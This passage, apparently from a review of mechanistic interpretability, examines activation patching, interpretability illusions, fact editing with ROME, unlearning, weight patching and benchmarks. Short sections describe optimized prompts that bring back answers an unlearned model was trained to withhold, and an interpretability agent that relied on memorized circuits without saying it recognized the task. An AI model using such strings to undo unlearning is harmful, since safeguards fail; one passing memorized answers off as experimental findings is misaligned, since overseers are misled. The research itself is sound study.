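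The best edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the unrestricted training, but so did the best edits at many of the random sets, including sets that had failed with the original recipe. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

If any of five unrelated heads can make the model truthful, a successful edit at one of them isn't evidence that truthfulness is located there. The study tests edits as a way to confirm a finding, but it doesn't test activation patching as a way to find heads, because the original 16 heads came from probes. It also covers only one behaviour in one model. The chosen heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure how the model ranks fixed answers rather than what it writes.

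Wang and Veitch point out that "localization" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, it means that an edit at a location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows by definition. In the strongest sense, it means that the location is the only one that matters, or at least a necessary one. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads would require localization in the strong sense.

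### A patch that activates an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can succeed at a place that the model doesn't normally use. They studied patches that change only part of a component's activation. A feature such as "the repeated name came first" may correspond to one direction in the activation, so a researcher may want to replace the value along that direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

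patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

where the target is the activation in the run being changed and the source is the activation from the other run.

Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal. The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected. The second unit, h₂, could affect the output, but it is dormant because its value is always 0.

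Suppose x is 1 in the target run and 5 in the source run. Patching h₃ alone gives the hidden values (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the source run. Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections onto v are 1/√2 in the target and 5/√2 in the source, so patching along v adds (4/√2)v, or (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

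This patch works exactly as well as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the normal computation. The difference between the two inputs comes from h₁, and the effect on the output comes from h₂. The patch connects them by giving h₂ a value it never has in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

### A misleading and a faithful direction in GPT-2 small

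A transformer's MLP layers have many dimensions that could contribute to such illusions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 neuron activations and then uses a matrix to convert them to the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations are therefore disconnected, like h₁, and have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about the position of the name to avoid. MLP layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov's team used distributed alignment search, a gradient descent method, to find the direction whose patching best makes the model answer as if the two names in the opening clause had swapped places. They ran the search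 once on the neurons of MLP layer 8 and once on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final word, and tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

The table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 0 the patch has no effect, and above 100 the model on average prefers the wrong name. For the residual stream, the "readable" part of a direction is the part that can affect the name movers' queries.

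| What the team patched | Neurons of MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only the unreadable part | 0 | 13.9 |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching every neuron, which includes that direction, slightly helped the right answer. Removing the direction's unreadable part eliminated most of the effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The small network showed the same pattern. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is not evidence of what the layer learned in training.

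The team's success case is the direction in the residual stream, whose effect hardly depends on the unreadable part. The team also calculated a second direction from the gradient of the name movers' attention, without any search. Its cosine similarity with the first was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write along the direction that the search found, as the circuit predicts.

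The residual stream is a safer place to search than an MLP layer because everything that earlier layers pass forward at a position has to go through the stream, while a signal can bypass an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

### From patches to fact edits

The same mechanism can explain why ROME works at layers where tracing shows little effect. If x stands for the neuron activations of the edited MLP layer, ROME's rank-one update adds a(b · x) to the layer's output, where b responds to the subject and a pushes the model towards the new answer. A patch along one direction also adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on x. In the small network, changing the weight of h₁ from 0 to 1 is an edit of this kind, and it would double the output even though h₁ had no influence on it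 before.

An edit to an MLP layer can succeed even if the layer doesn't hold the fact. The residual stream carries the subject's identity past every MLP layer, so each layer's neurons respond differently to different subjects. The edited layer's output weights can write in any direction of the stream, including one that promotes the new answer. The edit only has to make the layer write in that direction when its neurons respond to the subject.

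Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for directions to patch that would make the model give the Colosseum's location for the Eiffel Tower, and did the same for other pairs of facts. These patches usually worked in the middle layers, but they failed without the disconnected part of the direction, and patching all the neurons had almost no effect. Each patch has a matching rank-one edit that produces the same output at the patched token, and the model's predictions barely differed between the patch and the edit.

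The team also approximated each ROME edit with an intervention along a single direction. The approximations were very similar to the edits in layers 20 to 35. When the team removed the disconnected part from the approximation, its rewrite scores fell below 0.001. Causal tracing had peaked at layer 15 in this model, so the explanation covers layers where the traces gave little reason to expect edits to succeed. It does not cover the lowest layers, where ROME also worked in GPT-J. The team didn't check whether related facts changed along with the edited one.

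Makelov and colleagues see nothing wrong with an edit that uses a dormant pathway, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But the edit's success does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, reproduced the main measurements on the name task in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Patching the direction in the residual stream made the model switch names in 70 per cent of cases, while patching the one in the MLP layer did so in 4 per cent. Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" and to the test for illusions.

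Their first argument uses the small network again, where both sides regard h₃ as the right direction. Its vector, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs of 1 and 5, patching h₃ gives 5, but patching along the readable part gives only 1.8, a fifth of the full change. By this test, the right direction would count as an illusion.

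That result depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it. The rescaled direction, about (0, 0.89, 0.45), gives the full 5, not the larger loss they expect. The misleading direction has the same readable part after rescaling, so it passes too. A network with a single output number has only one readable direction, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones there. This weakens the objection, but it also means that the small network can't show that the test works.

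Their second argument is that changing the answer in 4 per cent of cases amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several components send the position signal, so one that removes almost half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Three such components together would change it.

The third argument concerns the factual experiment, which searched for a direction using one pair of facts at a time. A direction fitted to one pair may do no more than produce the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. The conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), partly supports this, reporting that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small data set. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. The objection is weaker against the comparison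 with ROME, because ROME also fits each edit to one fact.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a real location. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the small network's hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the right one, and that MLP layer 8 could contain two signals that carry the position information and cancel each other out. They think such a pair is unlikely, because every MLP layer between two communicating heads would probably have to contain one. Wu and colleagues would treat such structure as a discovery about the network. On either view, the layer as a whole passes on almost none of the position signal in an ordinary run, even though the patch succeeds.

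### Editing the lookup stage

Wang and Veitch found no advantage for the localized heads once the edits were good enough. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of localization for choosing which weights to train in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and found a large advantage for one and none for the other.

Guo and colleagues considered two kinds of localization. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, ranks components by their effect on the answer. The second kind looks for the stage at which the model retrieves the fact. Earlier research had suggested that MLP layers first add facts about the subject to the residual stream (lookup), and that later components turn the relevant fact into an answer (extraction). Guo and colleagues wanted to edit only the lookup layers.

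They found these layers in two ways. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this, so they used path patching. They first found the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLP layers that have the largest effect on the answer through those components.

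They then trained only the selected weights, with one objective for the new answers and two to preserve other facts and general language ability. They kept the number of trainable weights equal across output tracing, lookup and random selections, and trained the whole model as another baseline. Output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which agrees with the doubts Hase and colleagues raised about causal tracing.

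The lookup edits held up better than the others when the team changed the format of the question. After the team gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful extent to multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. They beat the other localizations by more than 40 per cent in accuracy on the new answer. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions, and they did best on paraphrases when the team edited all the facts at once. When the team changed the sport of every player of one sport to golf, however, most methods did about equally well.

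A second test checked whether the old facts were still in the model. The team retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. If an edit had removed the information, this retraining should not recover it. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the old answers, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits. These figures come only from the athlete task, because relearning on the other tasks was either too easy or too hard after every kind of edit to allow a comparison.

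Probes gave similar results. After output-tracing edits, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport with almost 100 per cent accuracy. The old fact was therefore still available in the model, and the edit had mainly changed how later components turned it into an answer. After lookup edits, the probes found the old sport less often and the new one earlier in the model.

These results restore a link between location and editing, but for a different kind of localization. Causal tracing identifies states that can restore the answer, and many components can do that, including those that only read a fact and pass it on. Guo and colleagues looked for the components that supply the fact to the ones that write the answer. On CounterFact they did this with path patching, which is also an intervention. The improvement comes from measuring an effect along particular routes, which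 requires an idea of the mechanism first.

The study also does not refute the main finding of Hase and colleagues. Its layers were chosen for each model and data set, without testing whether facts are easier to edit at layers where their traces are stronger. It provides better evidence than a successful edit alone because it compares locations of equal size and requires more than the right answer to one prompt.

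### Old answers that return

An edit can pass the usual tests even though a short addition to the prompt brings back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, they edit a model so that it completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt, the edited model goes back to "Joe Biden".

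The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer after three kinds of edit, including one made with AlphaEdit, a more recent method. The prompts began with one of three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that states the old fact. Without this opening text, all three edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case.

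| Editing method | After a summary (%) | After repetition (%) | After a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Xie and colleagues included in the test set only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third method. The figures show that such prompts exist and that they often work against other editing methods too.

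The team traced part of the effect to attention heads in later layers, which add information about the old answer at the end of the prompt. When they set the most prominent of these heads to zero after ROME edits, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57 to 36 per cent, but that of the new answer rose only from 16 to 21 per cent. The heads therefore explain only part of the reversal. Since all three openings contain the old answer, some of these heads may be copying it from the prompt, as name movers do. In that case, the return of the old answer would not show that the model had kept the fact.

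Xie and colleagues found a related pattern in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget selected information. They used gradient ascent, which makes selected text less probable, to remove what Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew about particular subjects. They kept the questions that the model then declined to answer, tried to optimize a string of text for each that would make the model answer again, and found 50 cases where this worked. Removing selected parts of the active later heads' output lowered the average probability of the original answer from 54 to 29 per cent.

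### Which weights produce a signal

Guo and colleagues needed a theory of factual recall to separate lookup from extraction. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swap weights instead of activations to try to separate a signal's origin from its route. They use two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version that follows instructions better after further training. They copy one component's weights from the further-trained model into the base model, keep the prompt the same, and measure how much of the trained behaviour appears.

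Copying weights from a trained model into its base model can give a different answer from activation patching. Suppose training changes a neuron so that it outputs 1 instead of 0 when the prompt asks for capital letters, and a later head, whose weights are the same in both models, copies that value to the end of the prompt. Inserting the head's activation from the trained model into the base model restores the signal, so activation patching marks the head as important. Copying the neuron's weights also restores the signal, but copying the head's weights does nothing because the neuron still outputs 0.

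The team's measure uses a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction. They obtain it by averaging the difference between activations on prompts with the instruction and without it. The score for a component c is

recovery = (similarity with c's weights copied − similarity in base model) / (similarity in trained model − similarity in base model)

where similarity means how closely the model's state matches that direction.

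For an instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mainly picked out heads in the middle layers. Weight patching mainly picked out neurons in earlier layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Removing a few of the heads did severe damage, but restoring them in the base model brought back little of the behaviour. Restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that the neurons help to create. When they traced the inputs of the top 20 heads backwards, an average of about 35 per cent of the neurons they found had also been picked out by weight patching.

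Weight patching can only find weights that differ between the two models, so it locates what the additional training changed, and the base model may already have contained much of the mechanism. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the sources they find as "candidate" sources, relative to a pair of models. They also studied only the six instructions for which they could find a reliable direction, and no factual edits. Their results support the distinction between where information acts and which weights produce it, but they do not show where GPT stores the location of the Space Needle.

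None of these studies can check its localization against a known answer, because nobody knows which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model. Comparing it with another localization method would only measure whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, chooses the weights before the model sees the information and then makes the model store it there. A researcher can then test whether an unlearning method changes the right weights as well as whether the model stops giving the answer. Because the storage is artificial, a method that finds facts confined to chosen weights may not find facts that ordinary training has spread more widely. *LACUNA* also cites a 2025 finding that success at unlearning, like success at editing, is not causally related to targeting the parameters that localization methods select.

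## Whether findings from interventions deserve extra trust

Researchers have found gaps in both of the best-known patching results, but much of the field still treats interventions as its strongest kind of evidence.

### Who gives the credit

In their paper on the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues trace the idea that ablation is a "gold standard" for evidence in interpretability to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, an essay by Leavitt and Morcos (2020). The phrase doesn't appear in the essay's main text. Leavitt and Morcos object to conclusions that rest on striking images or on neurons with an intuitive meaning, and they show how to turn a vague claim into one that an experiment could refute. Their example is the claim that neurons selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks function, which no result could contradict. Their better version predicts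 that ablating those neurons will reduce accuracy. They describe ablation as "capable of addressing causality".

They also explain that ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop a particular kind of neuron, because it removes the neuron from a network that learned to work with it in place. They had tested this for neurons that respond mainly to one class of input by training networks with a penalty on them. These neurons turned out to be largely unnecessary, and having fewer of them sometimes improved performance.

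*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) ranks head ablation as the strongest available method for establishing causal relationships in neural networks, but warns that ablation can put a model in an unnatural state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call interventions "perhaps the most powerful approach" to finding out what a network's internal states encode. They add that researchers often use interventions as the final test of features found by correlational methods.

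The argument for this credit has five premises:

1. An intervention shows cause.
2. The altered model works like the intact one.
3. The size of an effect tracks the component's importance.
4. The result holds for other prompts and methods.
5. The result shows where to act.

Interventions, unlike probes, test causation. Using a measured effect to support claims about how the model works without the intervention requires further premises, and each needs its own evidence.

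### An intervention shows cause

This premise is the safest of the five, because an intervention rules out the hidden common cause that Joshi and colleagues describe for probes.

However, researchers have to change the right activation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. The code set a head-sized slice of numbers to zero after this mixing instead of before it.

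Suppose a layer has two heads that output 1 and 2, and a matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (3, −1). Removing the first head should give (2, −2). Setting the first number to zero after the matrix is applied gives (0, −1), which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

Huang compared the faulty and correct code on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty code measured a causal effect, but not the effect of removing a head.

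An intervention that changes nothing is much weaker evidence, because the component may be redundant, as in an OR gate.

Even a clear effect doesn't establish which mechanism produced it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions needed to infer a circuit from a patching result: that the chosen components include every causal route, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the metric captures the property of interest. None of the ten papers they reviewed had a section on such assumptions.

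Lin and Liu report the same result for another 30 papers, but the two people who coded those papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal such a section. Lin and Liu are also unfair to the indirect-object paper by Wang and colleagues. They describe it as patching 10 heads and criticize it for not stating that the circuit includes all causal pathways. In fact, the paper lists 26 heads, tests for missing parts and reports that the circuit failed the hardest test.

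### The altered model works like the intact one

Two earlier cases count against giving findings from interventions extra trust. GPT-2 small's backup heads contribute more once the name movers are removed, and Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers by patching a direction that depends on an unused pathway. Grant and colleagues show that interventions often push activations outside their normal range, which makes such side effects more likely.

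Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and the normal activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. It can be proved that some patches of this kind will leave the normal range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the patched numbers.

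Grant and colleagues then measured the problem for three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two classes of activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The third is distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other.

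Leaving the normal range can be harmless. If an intervention changes an activation only in directions that later layers ignore, the output stays the same. The harmful cases are those in which the altered activation switches on a pathway that is silent in ordinary runs. In their example, the activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

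unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is above zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations to turn them into A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
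| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches produce the expected answer, but the first does so through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the first patch had reproduced what the network does for class A.

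To confirm that the patch depended on an unnatural state, Grant and colleagues moved the patched activations to the nearest mixture of the two A activations, and the answer A disappeared. This check is weaker than it looks because the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives zero on all three units even though it is halfway between two activations that the network classifies as A.

A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal. Normally, the signal can't produce C while it is below 1. After the first patch, any signal above 0.75 produces C. Researchers who tested the patch only with weaker signals would have missed this side effect.

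As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for directions. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should have the same meaning. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In small artificial networks, directions that kept activations closer to natural ones also worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that staying close doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

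The best defence of giving interventions extra trust is that unnatural activations matter more for some claims than for others. A researcher who claims only that a direction affects the answer doesn't need every internal step to be natural. Grant and colleagues think that large enough sets of test interventions will be sufficient for many practical projects. Inserting a component's output from another real prompt is also a milder intervention than adding noise, although its combination with the rest of the run may be new.

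### The size of an effect tracks importance

Removing all three name movers, the attention heads that write the answer, lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5 per cent. Noising just one of these heads, L9H6, improved the model's performance. A component can therefore be important even if intervening on it has little effect.

Someone could defend the premise by defining importance as the damage from ablation, a definition that McGrath and colleagues say seems reasonable. But under that definition, a head that writes much of the answer counts as unimportant whenever another head could replace it.

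The choice of metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. On the copying task it was right 99.5 per cent of the time, and there an ablation can make the right word much less likely without changing the top answer. If the probability of the right word falls from 90 to 60 per cent, accuracy stays the same, but the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 0.41. Huang therefore ranked heads by log probability.

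A more practical defence, close to what Rushing and Nanda argue for circuits, is that large effects are informative even though small ones are not. On Huang's copying task, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on two separate halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the large effects were not accidents of the sample.

### The result holds for other prompts and methods

The indirect-object circuit's score rose from 0.895 to 2.586 on sentences in which both names repeat, and it also varied with the type of ablation. The best defence of the circuit is that its heads' roles carry over better than its scores.

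Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching analysis on GPT-2 medium and found all the kinds of head that Wang and colleagues had described, with one difference. GPT-2 small's negative name movers attend to both names, but GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, L19H1, which attends only to the repeated name and makes that name less likely. This head therefore helps the model, and it was the most important head for the logit difference.

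They then analysed a second task, Colored Objects. The prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2 per cent of heads for the name task with those for Colored Objects. The two sets contained 32 distinct heads, of which 25 were in both. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads detect that the prompt has mentioned the object before, and mover heads copy a word to the output. The main difference is in the step between these. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from certain positions, while in Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads supply information about which object the question is about.

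The team tested the content gatherers by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about chance level for three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9 per cent.

The overlap is good evidence that GPT-2 medium reuses components, but both circuits came from the same method, so it doesn't show that another method would find them. Mueller and colleagues add some support by replicating the finding that the four S-inhibition heads carry separate signals for the position and the identity of the repeated name. When they assigned each signal to whole heads, the best match gave position to L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, and identity to L8H10. Directions within the heads separated the signals better, but the fit was still rough. Even the best directions for position had a mean squared error of 1.93, or a typical error of about 1.4 logits.

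### The result shows where to act

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing added almost nothing to predictions of where a fact edit would succeed, and Wang and Veitch found random heads that worked as well as localized ones. Guo and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, because their lookup edits, which were based on knowledge of the mechanism, worked better than edits based on output tracing.

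Merullo and colleagues also used a circuit to decide where to intervene. The inhibition heads that help with the name task were active on Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over the right colour as well as the wrong ones. The team forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours in each prompt. This raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent and introduced no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative head gave 78.1 per cent.

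The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the changes in later layers, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong when they intervened on the heads. On prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads in those layers paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

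The intervention shows that the inhibition heads can control the movers on a new task. A developer couldn't use it as a repair, because it requires knowing the answer to each prompt. It also leaves open whether intervening on other heads in the same way would work as well. In Wang and Veitch's study, that comparison undermined the case for the localized heads.

### How interventions compare with other methods

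One reason to favour interventions is that the alternatives may be worse. Part of the MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests how well methods find variables inside a model. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one, and the method must find the part of the model's activations that holds one of the algorithm's variables.

The benchmark grades the answer by patching that part from one prompt into another. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, which requires a carry, and the patch comes from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the method has found the part that represents the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of patches that produce the predicted answer.

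Distributed alignment search learns new directions in the activation, using the algorithm's predictions as training labels. Two of the other methods use the predictions only to choose among existing units, which are either single numbers in the activation (which the benchmark calls neurons) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. As a baseline, the benchmark patches the entire activation. The table gives average scores across layers for Gemma-2-2B.

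| Variable | Alignment search | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple multiple choice | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right option, school science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| The carry in two-digit addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

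The supervised search did best on almost every variable, and autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. No method found the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where scores were at chance, and there were only faint signs of it in Llama-3.1-8B. Either these models don't use a carry, or they represent it in a form that none of the methods can capture.

This is good evidence about the methods' relative merit. A researcher who already has a hypothesis and training examples should prefer a supervised search to the features of an autoencoder trained without the hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because the search learns its directions from the same algorithm the benchmark uses for grading.

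A high score on the benchmark means only that patching has the intended effect, not that the winning method is reliable. A direction that acts through a normally inactive pathway could score as well as one the model actually uses. Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction in GPT-2 small with the same kind of search.

In another part of the benchmark, the correct circuit is known because Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the name task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

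In a test where the correct answer was known, attribution patching scored 0.73, and its best variant scored 0.81. A method that uses no interventions and compares the directions in which components write and read scored 0.71. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. In GPT-2 small, where methods are graded by patching, exact patching did better than any other method. Its low score on the known answer comes from only one model and may be due to the small number of examples, which Mueller and colleagues limited because exact patching is slow. Still, the result shows that a method can fail to find a known answer even if it does very well when graded by patching.

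### The circuit as an answer key

Researchers have worked out circuits by hand for only a few behaviours, so developers of automated methods have often used those circuits as answer keys, judging a new method by how many of a published circuit's components it found. In MIB, the test on the name task searches for variables only in the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) questioned this use of overlap. It compared edge attribution patching with a refinement, EAP-IG, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods found most of the components in the hand-made circuits, but the circuits they produced were not equally faithful. On subject–verb agreement, edge attribution patching gave a completely unfaithful circuit until the team allowed 1,000 connections. It had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP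 layer. The team had to remove many heads because the lack of important connections like this one left them with no input. On the name task, circuits from exact patching soon passed a score of 0.8, while both approximations levelled off around 0.6.

They also tested how well a circuit for one task works on another. Overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but overlap was a poor predictor in the middle of the range. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58 per cent of their components, yet the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task and the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure can't predict both results. The 25 shared heads in GPT-2 medium are therefore not enough evidence without the intervention on the inhibition heads.

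Hanna and colleagues warn that hand-made circuits may be unreliable as a ground truth. This concern applies to the indirect-object circuit, whose list of backup heads depends on a threshold that Wang and colleagues called arbitrary. The circuit also fails its own completeness test, so an automated method scored against it would be penalized for finding a component it is missing.

AI systems that do interpretability research add a further problem, because their training data may already include the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it prompts for a task and a list of the components in a published circuit. The agent ran its own patching and attention experiments and described each component, and GPT-5 compared these descriptions with those in the original papers. The agent seemed competitive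 with human experts on six published circuits.

When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed most of the heads by layer and number and described their roles. It wrongly included L1H4, which isn't in the circuit, among the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, which served as Claude's judge, also recalled the circuit, so both models had already seen the answer. The problem was easy to miss because Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task and usually avoided the original paper's terms.

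To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Scores changed little until scrambled data made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain that fall, but it may explain why scores changed so little before it.

The published descriptions could also be wrong. An earlier paper had labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

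One proposed test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The test treats the size of the change as a distance between heads and measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether heads are closer to others in their class than to heads in other classes. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, compared with an average of −0.28 for random groupings. This supports the published classes but doesn't show that the list is complete.

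### Controls that would earn the credit

A good control repeats an intervention with one feature changed, to test a different explanation of the result. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses several such controls on an abstract pattern task. Each example in the prompt has three arbitrary words, and the third word repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). The model must complete a new line by the same rule.

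With no examples in the prompt to show it the ABA rule, Gemma-2-2B followed that rule 1 per cent of the time. Wessel patched the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a run with ten examples into the run with none. Seven of the heads were "induction" heads, which predict the next step in the pattern, and nine were "retrieval" heads, which fetch the word. After the patch, the model followed the rule 56 per cent of the time.

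| Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching any heads would help | Patch random heads from outside the circuit | Under 1 per cent |
| The patch simply supplies the answer word | Patch only the retrieval heads | 18 per cent |
| The two words in the prompt determine the answer | Use donors that followed different rules | The answer changed with the donor's rule |
| The patch carries particular words, not a rule | Use a donor with the same rule but different words, and patch only the induction heads | 73 per cent of the ordinary effect |

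The last row, where the donors' words were shuffled, is the most informative about what the heads represent. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches from these donors worked almost as well as patches from donors that shared the prompt's words (36 against 39 per cent accuracy). They lost part of their effect in Gemma-2-2B and more of it in Qwen3-4B, so the heads in those two models seem to carry some information about particular words as well as the rule.

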